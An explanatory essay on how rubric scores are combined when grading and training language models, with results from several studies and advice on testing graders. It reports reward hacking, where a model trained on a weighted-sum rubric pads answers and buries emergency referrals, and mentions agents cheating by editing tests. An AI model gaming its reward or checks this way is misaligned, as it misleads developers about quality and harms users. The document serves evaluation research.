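Compensatory scoring overrates answers that make up for a serious omission with easy points. A fixed set of answers may include some of these by chance, but a model trained with this scoring can learn to produce them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) measured this effect in medical advice.

The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical requests with about 20 to 30 criteria each. A judge decided every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the verdicts. The team then scored the model on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage uses the detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. The team never used these in training.

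Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Coverage also rose for the larger Qwen3-8B, while appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that the training had worked.

The trained 4B model also wrote about four times as much as it had before training. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One of them requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. In another answer, the model wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call 911.

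The study's explanation is that a weighted sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. Deciding whether a patient needs urgent care takes medical reasoning, while a reminder to drink water is easy to add. If both earn the same number of points, a model can raise its reward most easily by adding reminders. To test this before training the model, the team edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100.

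| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the criteria removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the key recommendation had little effect on the score under any of the three rules. This may be because the untrained answers already failed most groups, and a group that has failed can't lose any more credit. Grouping therefore seems to work mainly by removing the reward for padding, and much less by increasing the penalty for omissions.

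### How grouping changes the incentive

The study's own method, ProRubric, divides each list of criteria into two to five groups. A group receives its full weight if the answer meets every criterion in it, and zero otherwise. The score is the weighted average over the groups.

Suppose a group carries a share W of the total weight, and the model meets criterion i with probability p(i), independently of the others. If p(i) rises slightly, the expected score rises at the rate

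W × Π p(j)

where the product runs over the other criteria in the group. Take a group of four equally weighted criteria with W = 0.4. Under a plain sum, each criterion always pays 0.1. In the group, a criterion pays 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.05 if the model meets each of the others half the time, and 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.29 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. An isolated easy point is worth less than before, and the last missing piece of a nearly complete group is worth almost three times as much.

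ProRubric also has a language model rewrite each group as a short paragraph ending with a failure clause, a condition that fails the group whatever else the answer contains. In one example, a user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria, and the rewritten version has four groups: recognising an emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). The first group fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation.

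But ProRubric is a much milder change than a gate at the top of the tree, because points earned in one group can still make up for points lost in another. An answer that never recommends urgent care can earn the full weight of the other three groups and score 174/233 = 0.75. The same answer would score zero in a gated tree with emergency recognition as a critical item.

### Which changes helped

The team also trained Qwen3-4B with several other rewards. The results for trained models are averages over three training runs.

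| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the original list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
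| ProRubric with graded credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no value, and penalised needless tests. They made no real difference, which fits the fever example, where enough easy points could outweigh even a heavily weighted essential criterion. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the fall.

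Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. But one overall score from 1 to 10 did just as well, and so did four levels of credit for each group. The study therefore neither shows nor claims that all-or-nothing scoring is best. Under all the rules that helped, no criterion earns credit on its own.

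With a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of eight answers used in training, so the model learned nothing from those sets. This probably explains the lower coverage.

None of these rules came close to restoring the original 54.1. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model and 11,700 for the model trained on the weighted sum. The sum across groups still rewards extra material, which probably explains part of the remaining loss.

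The experiment also changes more than the combining rule. For each group, the judge reads all the criteria together and returns one verdict, instead of giving separate verdicts for the program to combine. Reading the whole group may help the judge notice that important advice is buried, which it could miss when checking one item at a time. Part of the improvement may therefore come from asking the judge a better question. To isolate the rule's effect, the team would have to collect separate verdicts once and compute every reward from them.

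A simpler method, fine-tuning the same model to imitate a published set of good answers, each the best of six by rubric score, did better on the medical measures. The resulting model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than even the untrained model, and its coverage was about equal to ProRubric's. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the 8B version lost 12.0 points, while the versions trained with the weighted sum and with ProRubric each gained about seven.

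### How far the result extends

DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both measures. Its agreement with physicians' labels was a balanced F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. GPT-5.6-luna gave much lower scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order. It scored the untrained model at 33.7, the model trained on the weighted sum at 14.4, ProRubric at 20.3 and the model trained on grouped but unaltered criteria at 22.4. By this judge's scores, rewriting the criteria gave no benefit beyond grouping them.

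The team also had both judges compare answers without a rubric. The table gives the share of decided pairs in which the judge preferred the untrained model's medical answer.

| Compared with the untrained model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the weighted sum | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Model trained with ProRubric | 33.1% | 80.2% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, so the harm from that training doesn't depend on the physician criteria. They disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model. The comparison used no human readers, so we can't tell from it which judge is right.

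The weighted sum did less harm outside medicine. The team scored 200 answers in each subject on four general criteria, including relevance to the main request and lack of repetition. After training on the weighted sum, this score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better in every subject. With it, the score fell by 15.6 points in medicine, 3.7 in science and 0.3 in dialogue, and rose by 24.3 in writing. The study doesn't explain why writing improved under both rules.

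In science, whether the answers got worse depends on what the reader wants. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answer from the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs, apparently because it was more complete. On the four general criteria, however, it marked the trained model down for repetition and unneeded material. Rewarding each item separately is reasonable for a survey of research methods, where the user wants every method listed, but not for an answer to a parent with a feverish baby.

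### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) had earlier found a similar reversal. Judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original. The gains were mostly on criteria about completeness or whether the answer mentioned something. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Mahmoud and colleagues blamed rubrics that don't specify important ways for an answer to go wrong.

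This explanation is plausible, because no combining rule can penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. The unnecessary high-risk test in the editing experiment did not lower the weighted sum because no criterion forbade it. ProRubric's failure clauses did penalise the test, but a failure clause is in effect a new criterion. Only the version that groups the unaltered criteria measures the effect of grouping without added criteria.

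*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports an experiment in which the team added one criterion to every rubric. The criterion covered whether the response answered the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking.

| Training reward | Appropriateness without the criterion | Appropriateness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

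Adding the criterion to the weighted sum gained 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.9 from grouping the original criteria, so Mahmoud and colleagues were at least partly right. If the effects of the new criterion and ProRubric added up, the score would be 26.0 + 8.2 + 10.8 = 45.0, close to the actual 43.1. Missing criteria and the combining rule therefore look like largely separate causes, and fixing both is worthwhile.

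Two details weaken the case for the added criterion. It measures nearly the same thing as the physician criteria used in the test, so some gain was to be expected. It also had a large weight, equal to the sum of the original weights divided by the number of ProRubric groups. With four groups, it would make up a fifth of the new total weight.

The judge also applied this criterion unreliably. It rejected 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, and 81.7% after the team added terms from the rubric to them. Deleting an answer's key sentence raised the rejection rate to only 57.1%. Like grouping, the criterion mostly discouraged padding and did little to detect missing essentials. A rubric author who wants answers to include an essential recommendation should therefore also write a separate criterion for it.

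### Two tests on fixed verdicts

Two other studies applied different combining rules to the same judge verdicts, without any training, and their results seem to conflict on whether the rule matters.

In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, released in August 2026, a language model turns the written rubric into a small program before seeing any answers. For example, the program might combine factuality and completeness, then cap the result if a safety check fails. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scores each criterion, and the program combines these scores into a result on the rubric's scale of 1 to 5. For comparison, the team applied a flat weighted rule to the same criterion scores. The table shows how well each method's results matched the reference scores, averaged over six runs.

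| Data set | Exact match: sum | Exact match: program | Within one point: sum | Within one point: program | Rank correlation: sum | Rank correlation: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 44.26% | 50.05% | 77.03% | 78.75% | 0.649 | 0.659 |
| HelpSteer2 | 40.49% | 43.75% | 82.43% | 80.81% | 0.446 | 0.427 |
| BiGGen | 41.91% | 44.51% | 80.93% | 80.49% | 0.590 | 0.591 |
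| SummEval Relevance | 32.96% | 33.32% | 85.74% | 86.75% | 0.382 | 0.386 |

The program matched the exact score more often on all four sets, by 0.36 to 5.79 points. The smallest gain is less than the variation between runs. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, exact matches rose by 3.26 points while the other two measures got worse.

Changing the combining rule can make more scores match the reference exactly without ordering the answers any better. Suppose three answers have reference scores of 3, 4 and 5, and a rule gives them 3.2, 3.9 and 4.4. These round to 3, 4 and 4, so two of the three match. Adding 0.2 to every score gives 3.4, 4.1 and 4.6, which round to 3, 4 and 5. All three now match, although the order of the unrounded scores hasn't changed.

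Some of the program's gain may be of this kind. The comparison changes both how the program combines scores and how it converts them to whole numbers. The program also gave a 5 more often than rival grading methods did, which corrected the scores of some answers that deserved a 5 but raised the scores of others that deserved a 4. We can't tell from the study whether the combining or the conversion produced the gains, so it is weak evidence for gates in particular.

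Qian and colleagues applied four combining rules to identical leaves and verdicts, and compared how often the rubric picked the answer people preferred. The flat sum weighted each leaf by a model's rating of its importance from 1 to 5. The tree applied weights within the hierarchy. The other two rules added the weighting method of Shen and colleagues, which reduces double counting.

| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA | Llama 3.1 405B |
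|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Tree | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Flat sum with Shen and colleagues' weights | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree with Shen and colleagues' weights | 72.53% | 71.33% |

The tree did slightly worse than the flat sum with both judges. Only the 750 RubricBench requests in the sample have a preferred answer, so the gap of 0.60 points represents at most about five pairs and the gap of 1.67 points at most about 13. These gaps are too small to show that trees are worse, but the results provide no evidence that they are better. Weighting for correlated leaves didn't consistently help either, though the test doesn't show how much double counting there was to correct.

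### Why the results differ

One of the two studies measured exact scores, and the other measured choices between two answers. A score can change whenever the total crosses a rounding boundary, but a choice changes only if the order of the two answers does. If one answer passes every leaf that the other passes and at least one more, it wins under any set of positive weights, so weights can change the choice only when each answer passes a leaf that the other fails. For example, if answer A passes two leaves that B fails, and B passes one that A fails, B wins only if its one leaf outweighs A's two combined.

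The pairwise results in *Graph-Structured Rubrics* support this explanation. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the program picked the preferred answer 80.63% of the time, against 79.86% for the next-best method. On RubricBench, the figures were 83.62% and 83.35%. The advantage was below one percentage point on both sets, although the other methods used different verdicts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the combining rule.

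Gates are another possible reason. Qian and colleagues varied only the weights, so their result doesn't apply to critical items. The programs in *Graph-Structured Rubrics* could include gates and caps, but the study doesn't report how often these changed a score. A gate matters only for answers that fail a critical item and would otherwise score well. If 4% of answers fit that description, even a perfect gate can raise exact agreement by at most four percentage points, although those may be the answers a user most needs the grader to catch.

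Training can make such answers common. In ordinary answers, thoroughness and sound judgement tend to go together, so a weighted sum and a gate often rank answers the same way. A model trained on the sum can keep adding easy points without improving its judgement, until the two rules rank many of its answers differently. In a repeat of the medical training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps under the weighted sum. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at that point, though it later fell to 35.3. Lv and colleagues also got better results from training with their softer gate, GEAR, than with a flat sum.

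The imitation experiment suggests that the amount of optimisation matters. Imitating the best of six existing answers, chosen by rubric score, did not lower appropriateness, while hundreds of steps of training on a weighted sum more than halved it. The comparison is confounded because the imitated answers were probably better than anything the small model could write. Still, a combining rule that ranks existing answers well may rank new answers badly once developers train models on it.

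## Testing a grader before relying on it

Sound criteria, an accurate judge and a sensible formula can still produce misleading scores. A benchmark's author can use a few dozen answers to check for problems, and readers can repeat much of the checking if the author publishes the leaf verdicts.

### Grade answers of known quality

The first test of a grader should use answers whose correct scores you already know. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this for each of 100 programming tasks. The grader marks the task author's solution, the untouched code, and the code with only a comment added. The build stops unless the solution passes every criterion and the other two fail every criterion.

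An empty answer to the day-trip request should fail all six leaves, not just score zero, because a gate can set the score to zero even when a leaf gives credit for doing nothing. If the empty answer passes a leaf, that leaf probably checks only that a fault is absent, as in "does not recommend a closed museum".

Some tasks have further controls: 35 include a different but valid solution, 42 include a lazy one, and 30 include one that cheats, for example by editing the tests. For the day trip, the different but valid solution could be a table that lists the trains in reverse order. If that table loses credit, the grader is checking the form of the answer as well as its content.

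The author should then plant one fault in each of several copies of a correct answer. These are the right results for the day-trip tree with its gates and weights:

| Planted fault | Nodes that should change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Museum closed on Sunday | A fails and the root scores 0 | 0 |
| No return train | b2 fails and B scores 0 | 0.50 |
| Wrong fare | c2 fails and C scores 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Wrong phone number | D fails | 0.83 |

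Skipping must be off so that the other verdicts are visible. With the museum closed, B, C and D should still score 1. If removing the return train also fails the fare leaf, the two leaves overlap or failing one has affected the judge's verdict on the other. If removing the train brings the total to 0 instead of 0.50, B is probably marked critical by mistake. The total alone isn't enough to identify the failed leaf, since a wrong fare and a wrong phone number both give 0.83.

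One correct answer is too few to estimate how often a grader fails correct answers. Even if 20 different correct answers all pass, the grader could be failing as many as 14% of correct answers, since a grader with that error rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

Rubric authors also tend to plant the faults they had in mind when they wrote the rubric. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) graded reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. Their hand-written rubric caught all 60 reports with the kinds of faults its author expected, but none of the 12 that left out a weakness the author hadn't anticipated. Someone who hasn't read the rubric should therefore plant some of the faults.

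A test set made this way contains mostly faulty answers, so accuracy can favour a rubric that rejects nearly everything. In the same study, a model-written rubric passed only 5.6% of correct reports and rejected 98.6% of faulty ones, while the hand-written rubric passed 97.2% and rejected 83.3%. On a set that is 90% faulty, the model-written rubric would be 89% accurate and the hand-written one 85%. The author should therefore report the pass rate for correct answers and the rejection rate for faulty ones separately.

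### Recompute the scores under other rules

If the grader saves every leaf verdict, a program can recompute the scores under other rules without calling the judge again. Suppose three systems each plan ten one-day trips. A simplified tree has one critical leaf, which covers whether the trains run, and two non-critical leaves, which cover the fare and the museum's phone number.

| | System X | System Y | System Z |
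|---|---|---|---|
| Plans whose trains run | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Plans with the right fare | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Plans with the right phone number | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| **Score:** gate, fare weighted 3 and phone 1 | 0.60 | **0.65** | 0.53 |
| **Score:** gate, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.65** |
| **Score:** no gate, trains 3, fare 3, phone 1 | **0.83** | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| **Score:** flat average | **0.87** | 0.67 | 0.77 |

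Each system wins under at least one rule. Even with the gate on, Z leads if the fare counts for less than 1.5 times as much as the phone number, X leads if it counts for between 1.5 and 2 times as much, and Y leads if it counts for more than that. X writes the largest number of perfect plans but leaves the traveller without a train in four cases out of ten. Y and Z never do that, and Y is better than Z on fares but worse on phone numbers. An author who published only the first set of scores might claim that Y is the best planner, which the verdicts don't support.

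A change of order doesn't prove that the original rule was wrong. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives cases where equal weights favour a factually wrong answer with better style. The alternatives should be rules that someone would defend. One way to find them is to ask experts which criteria are essential, as *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* does. The paper then checks whether the weights follow the experts' order, and how much of the score an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion. A high figure, such as the 0.83 kept despite a missing return train in the ungated day-trip tree, should worry the rubric's author.

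The treatment of missing results can affect a ranking more than the weights do. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on behavioural experiments, ranked the models in the same order under four sets of weights and four grading rules. But the order of second to fourth place depended on whether the average included all sessions or only those that could be measured.

Claims that a ranking is robust also need checking. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a failed gate gives a score of zero, and failing certain essential criteria caps the score, for example at 0.60. Vrdoljak and colleagues state that removing these rules would not change the ranking of the seven models, but their figures show Grok 4.6 rising from 32.2 to 35.1 and moving from last place to fifth, ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max at 34.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 33.6. These three models are statistically tied under the original rules, so the claim is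 safe only for the top four.

### Count what causes the zeros

For each gate, the author should check how many answers it reduced to zero and how much credit they lost. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, gates zeroed eight runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash, but those runs would have scored almost nothing anyway. The 11 zeroed runs by Claude Opus 5.5 lost 0.43 on average. The author can at least publish the overall failure rate, as *OCTAVE* (2026) does for AI-written games, where 394 of 1,980 attempts (19.9%) failed the gate or produced no game.

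Such counts can change how readers interpret a ranking. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former consultants graded reports on 70 tasks. A report that got zero on any of five criteria scored zero overall. The last row of the table is derived from the first two.

| | o3-deep-research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
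| Average score out of 100 | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Reports given zero | 10.0% | 30.0% | 41.4% |
| Zeros on single criteria | 35 | 74 | 62 |
| Average of the other reports | 68 | 75 | 66 |

The o3 agent leads because only seven of its reports got zero. Each of those seven failed all five criteria. Claude had 29 reports that got zero, which failed about two criteria each, and 22 of them failed the criterion for accurate facts and sources. Among reports that did not get zero, Gemini's scored highest, but those reports cover different tasks for each agent. Under a stricter rule for accepting a report as good enough to use, the three agents had similar acceptance rates, from 13% to 16%.

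When one gate causes most of the zeros, the system being graded may have a real weakness, the criterion may be bad, or the judge may be making mistakes. To find out which, someone should read about 20 of the zeroed answers and their evidence before looking at the judge's reasons.

| What the reader finds | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer breaks the requirement and is no use to the user | Real weakness | Keep the gate |
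| The answer breaks the criterion as written, but the user could still use it | Bad criterion | Rewrite it or make it non-critical |
| The answer meets the criterion | Judge error or missing evidence | Fix the evidence, the wording or the judge |

A bad criterion usually fails nearly every system, and often the known correct answers too, while real weaknesses vary more between systems. A single failure rate can also combine very different failures. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where AI models build other agents, nearly half of the gate failures were crashes within one second, most of them in agents built by Qwen3.6. Common causes were misread input and attempts to install software where the task forbade it. Most of the other failures came after substantial work, often because the agent's own check had rejected its output.

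One task in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* deserves this kind of reading. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five attempts, while the much weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues present the task as a clear case of a gate catching bad work. They may be right, but a gate that rejected one valid approach could produce the same scores.

Gates on file format could fail runs whose content is correct. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-ran the graders from *Agents' Last Exam* on the saved outputs of five agents. They sorted the gates into those that protect the work itself, those that enforce a method and those that concern packaging, such as a missing field in a file. They looked for failed runs that had the right values in the wrong package and found none. They did find a different problem: when re-graded, between two and nine of each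 agent's recorded passes became failures.

### Compare totals with people's overall judgements

Even if the grader scores every leaf accurately, the rubric may still contain the wrong criteria. To check the criteria, people who haven't seen the rubric should read the answers and say which they would accept. Two people should judge each answer, because how often they agree with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the grader.

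The human study in *Mind2Web 2* left this step out. Its 99% accuracy shows that the judge applied the checks correctly, but not that an answer scoring 0.7 is more useful than one scoring 0.5. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that consistent grading can't show that a rubric measures what it should.

Asgari and colleagues found a large gap of this kind using responses from RAGTruth, a data set in which people had marked whether each AI response was faithful to its source. When a response had to pass all ten items on a sensible-looking checklist, the judge accepted 41% of the faithful responses, compared with 81% without the checklist. It rejected 95% of the unfaithful responses with the checklist and 88% without it.

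Under one check, an answer failed if it drew conclusions beyond what the source directly supports, and more than half of the 40 faithful answers failed. But answering a question from several passages requires modest conclusions, and the annotators had accepted them. Measuring leaf accuracy might not reveal this problem, because the judge may have applied the check exactly as written.

The direction of a disagreement between people and the grader helps locate the fault. If people reject answers that score highly, the rubric probably lacks a criterion or gives too little weight to an essential one. If they accept answers that score zero, a gate is probably too strict. Sometimes the fault is in the rule for combining verdicts. With the model-written rubric for security reports, allowing one failed check instead of none raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, without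 changing any verdicts. However, this would also let through any fault that only one check catches.

A language model's overall verdict is a poor substitute for a human's. Without a checklist, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every security report that omitted a finding, because its instructions didn't include checking for omissions.

### Test every revision

A rubric that has passed these tests can fail them after an edit. Asgari and colleagues (October 2026) measure what each check contributes before accepting a change, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

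Here the players are the checks, and the result is the rejection of an answer. Imagine adding the checks to an empty rubric in random order. The first check that rejects the answer gets the credit. If three checks reject it, each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. In general, if F is the set of checks that reject an answer, each check in F gets

1 / |F|

where |F| is the number of checks in the set, and every other check gets 0. This needs only the verdicts that the grader already has. The study's example has four checks, here called K, L, M and N, and five answers:

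| Answer | True quality | Rejected by | Share for each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faulty | K | 1 |
| 2 | Faulty | K, L | 1/2 |
| 3 | Faulty | L, M, N | 1/3 |
| 4 | Correct | N | 1 |
| 5 | Correct | None | None |

A check's catch credit is the sum of its shares over faulty answers, which is 1.5 for K. Its false-fail blame is the same sum over correct answers, which is 1 for N. A unique catch is a faulty answer that no other check rejects, and only K has one. Deleting N would therefore let a correct answer pass without letting any more faulty answers through, whereas deleting K would let one through.

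The measures change after each deletion. L and M are each safe to delete alone, but if both are deleted, only N would reject answer 3. A check can also have no credit only because no labelled answer contains the fault it tests for. The formula applies where every check must pass, as under a node whose children are all critical. In a weighted average, a leaf's effective weight already gives its share.

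The team then asked Claude models to revise rubrics by looking for ambiguity and gaps, a common way to improve them. After four rounds of revision by Claude Opus 5.5, the hand-written security rubric passed 5.6% of correct reports, down from 97.2%. The model had added requirements that were not in the task, such as giving advice on how to fix each weakness.

A second rubric, which the team had corrected using labelled reports, went wrong in the opposite way. Opus removed its general check for omitted weaknesses as too vague, and the share of unanticipated omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one series of revisions and 8% in another. Of the 186 checks that the models deleted across all the security rubrics, 78 had caught something no other check did, and only two had contributed to failing a report that should have passed.

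Tests written by a model can miss a faulty rubric. In one experiment, a model wrote test reports and revised a rubric until the judge agreed with the model on at least 71 of 72. The rubric still passed only 5.6% of correct reports, because the model had written the test reports to its own standard. A single revision based on 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate for correct reports to more than 80%.

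The most reliable acceptance test combined two rules. The first uses the three measures to block deleting a check that has a unique catch, adding a check that has false-fail blame, or rewriting a check so that it loses a unique catch or adds a false fail. The second prevents any change to checks that came from people or from labelled answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers passed, then the percentage of faulty answers caught. SummEdits is a set of summaries that people marked as consistent or inconsistent with a conversation.

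| Rubric | Before revision | Revised without the test | Revised with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, hand-written | 97.2 / 83.3 | 5.6 / 98.6 | 94.4 / 83.3 |
| Security, corrected from labels | 83.3 / 100 | 80.6 / 84.7 | 80.6 / 100 |
| RAGTruth, corrected from labels | 71.4 / 89.3 | 48.2 / 94.6 | 71.4 / 91.1 |
| SummEdits, corrected from labels | 78.4 / 81.6 | 58.8 / 85.7 | 68.6 / 85.7 |
| SummEdits, model-written | 72.5 / 79.6 | 58.8 / 87.8 | 68.6 / 81.6 |

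Asgari and colleagues report that testing rubric revisions lowered the share of faults caught by at most 4.1 points, but that figure covers only the rubrics corrected from labels on the two public data sets. The drop was 6.2 points for the model-written SummEdits rubric and 15.3 for the hand-written security rubric. The 15.3-point drop isn't a real loss, because the untested revision caught more faults only by rejecting almost everything.

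Freezing checks can also block improvements. In one series of RAGTruth revisions, the first rule alone produced a rubric that passed 85.7% of correct answers and caught 92.9% of faulty ones. With the freeze, the figures stayed at 71.4% and 89.3%. The judges and revisers were all Claude models and the samples were small, so other models may drift differently. An author can still apply the main lesson with little effort by re-grading the same labelled answers after every edit and rejecting the edit if either rate falls.

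### What to publish

Readers can repeat these tests only if the author publishes the tree, the weights, which items are critical or sequential, the combining formula and the verdict on each leaf. They also need the judge's exact version, because scores can change with the judge. When Rao and Callison-Burch graded the same reports with two judges, OpenAI's research system scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash. Google's system came first with both, but its lead over OpenAI's was statistically significant only with the Claude judge.

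The author should also state how many checks the grader skipped, how many judge calls failed, how many attempts were discarded, and how each counts toward the score. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran attempts that hit a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. Because they published that number, we can calculate that counting those attempts as zeros would have lowered its score from 67.3 to about 64, level with GPT-6 Astra's 63.7.

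Both the partial score and the full-success rate need a margin of error that covers the choice of tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, repeating the runs moved scores by at most 1.9 points either way, but the margin for a different choice of tasks was 3.3 to 5.5 points. *Mind2Web 2* reports only the variation between runs. With 120 test tasks, OpenAI Deep Research's full-success rate of 0.28 has a margin of up to about 0.08 from the choice of tasks, so its 0.01 lead over Grok DeeperSearch is too small to show that it is better.

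The *Mind2Web 2* team at first withheld most of its grading scripts, along with the program that generated them, because full publication carried two risks. The test material could end up in training data, and the scripts could be used as training rewards, which could amplify the rubrics' biases. The second concern is reasonable, given what training on a rubric score did to medical answers.

But keeping tests secret also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, and found serious faults in the tests or wording of 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. OpenAI also found evidence that models had memorised solutions, which is a risk of making tests public.

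The best compromise is probably to publish some tasks in full and keep the rest private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* publishes 24 tasks and keeps 76 private. For the private tasks, the author can release the combining rule, the gate-failure counts and the results of the tests on known answers, and let an outside auditor read the rubrics. The public tasks should be a random sample. If systems then score much higher on them than on the private tasks, developers have probably trained on the public ones.
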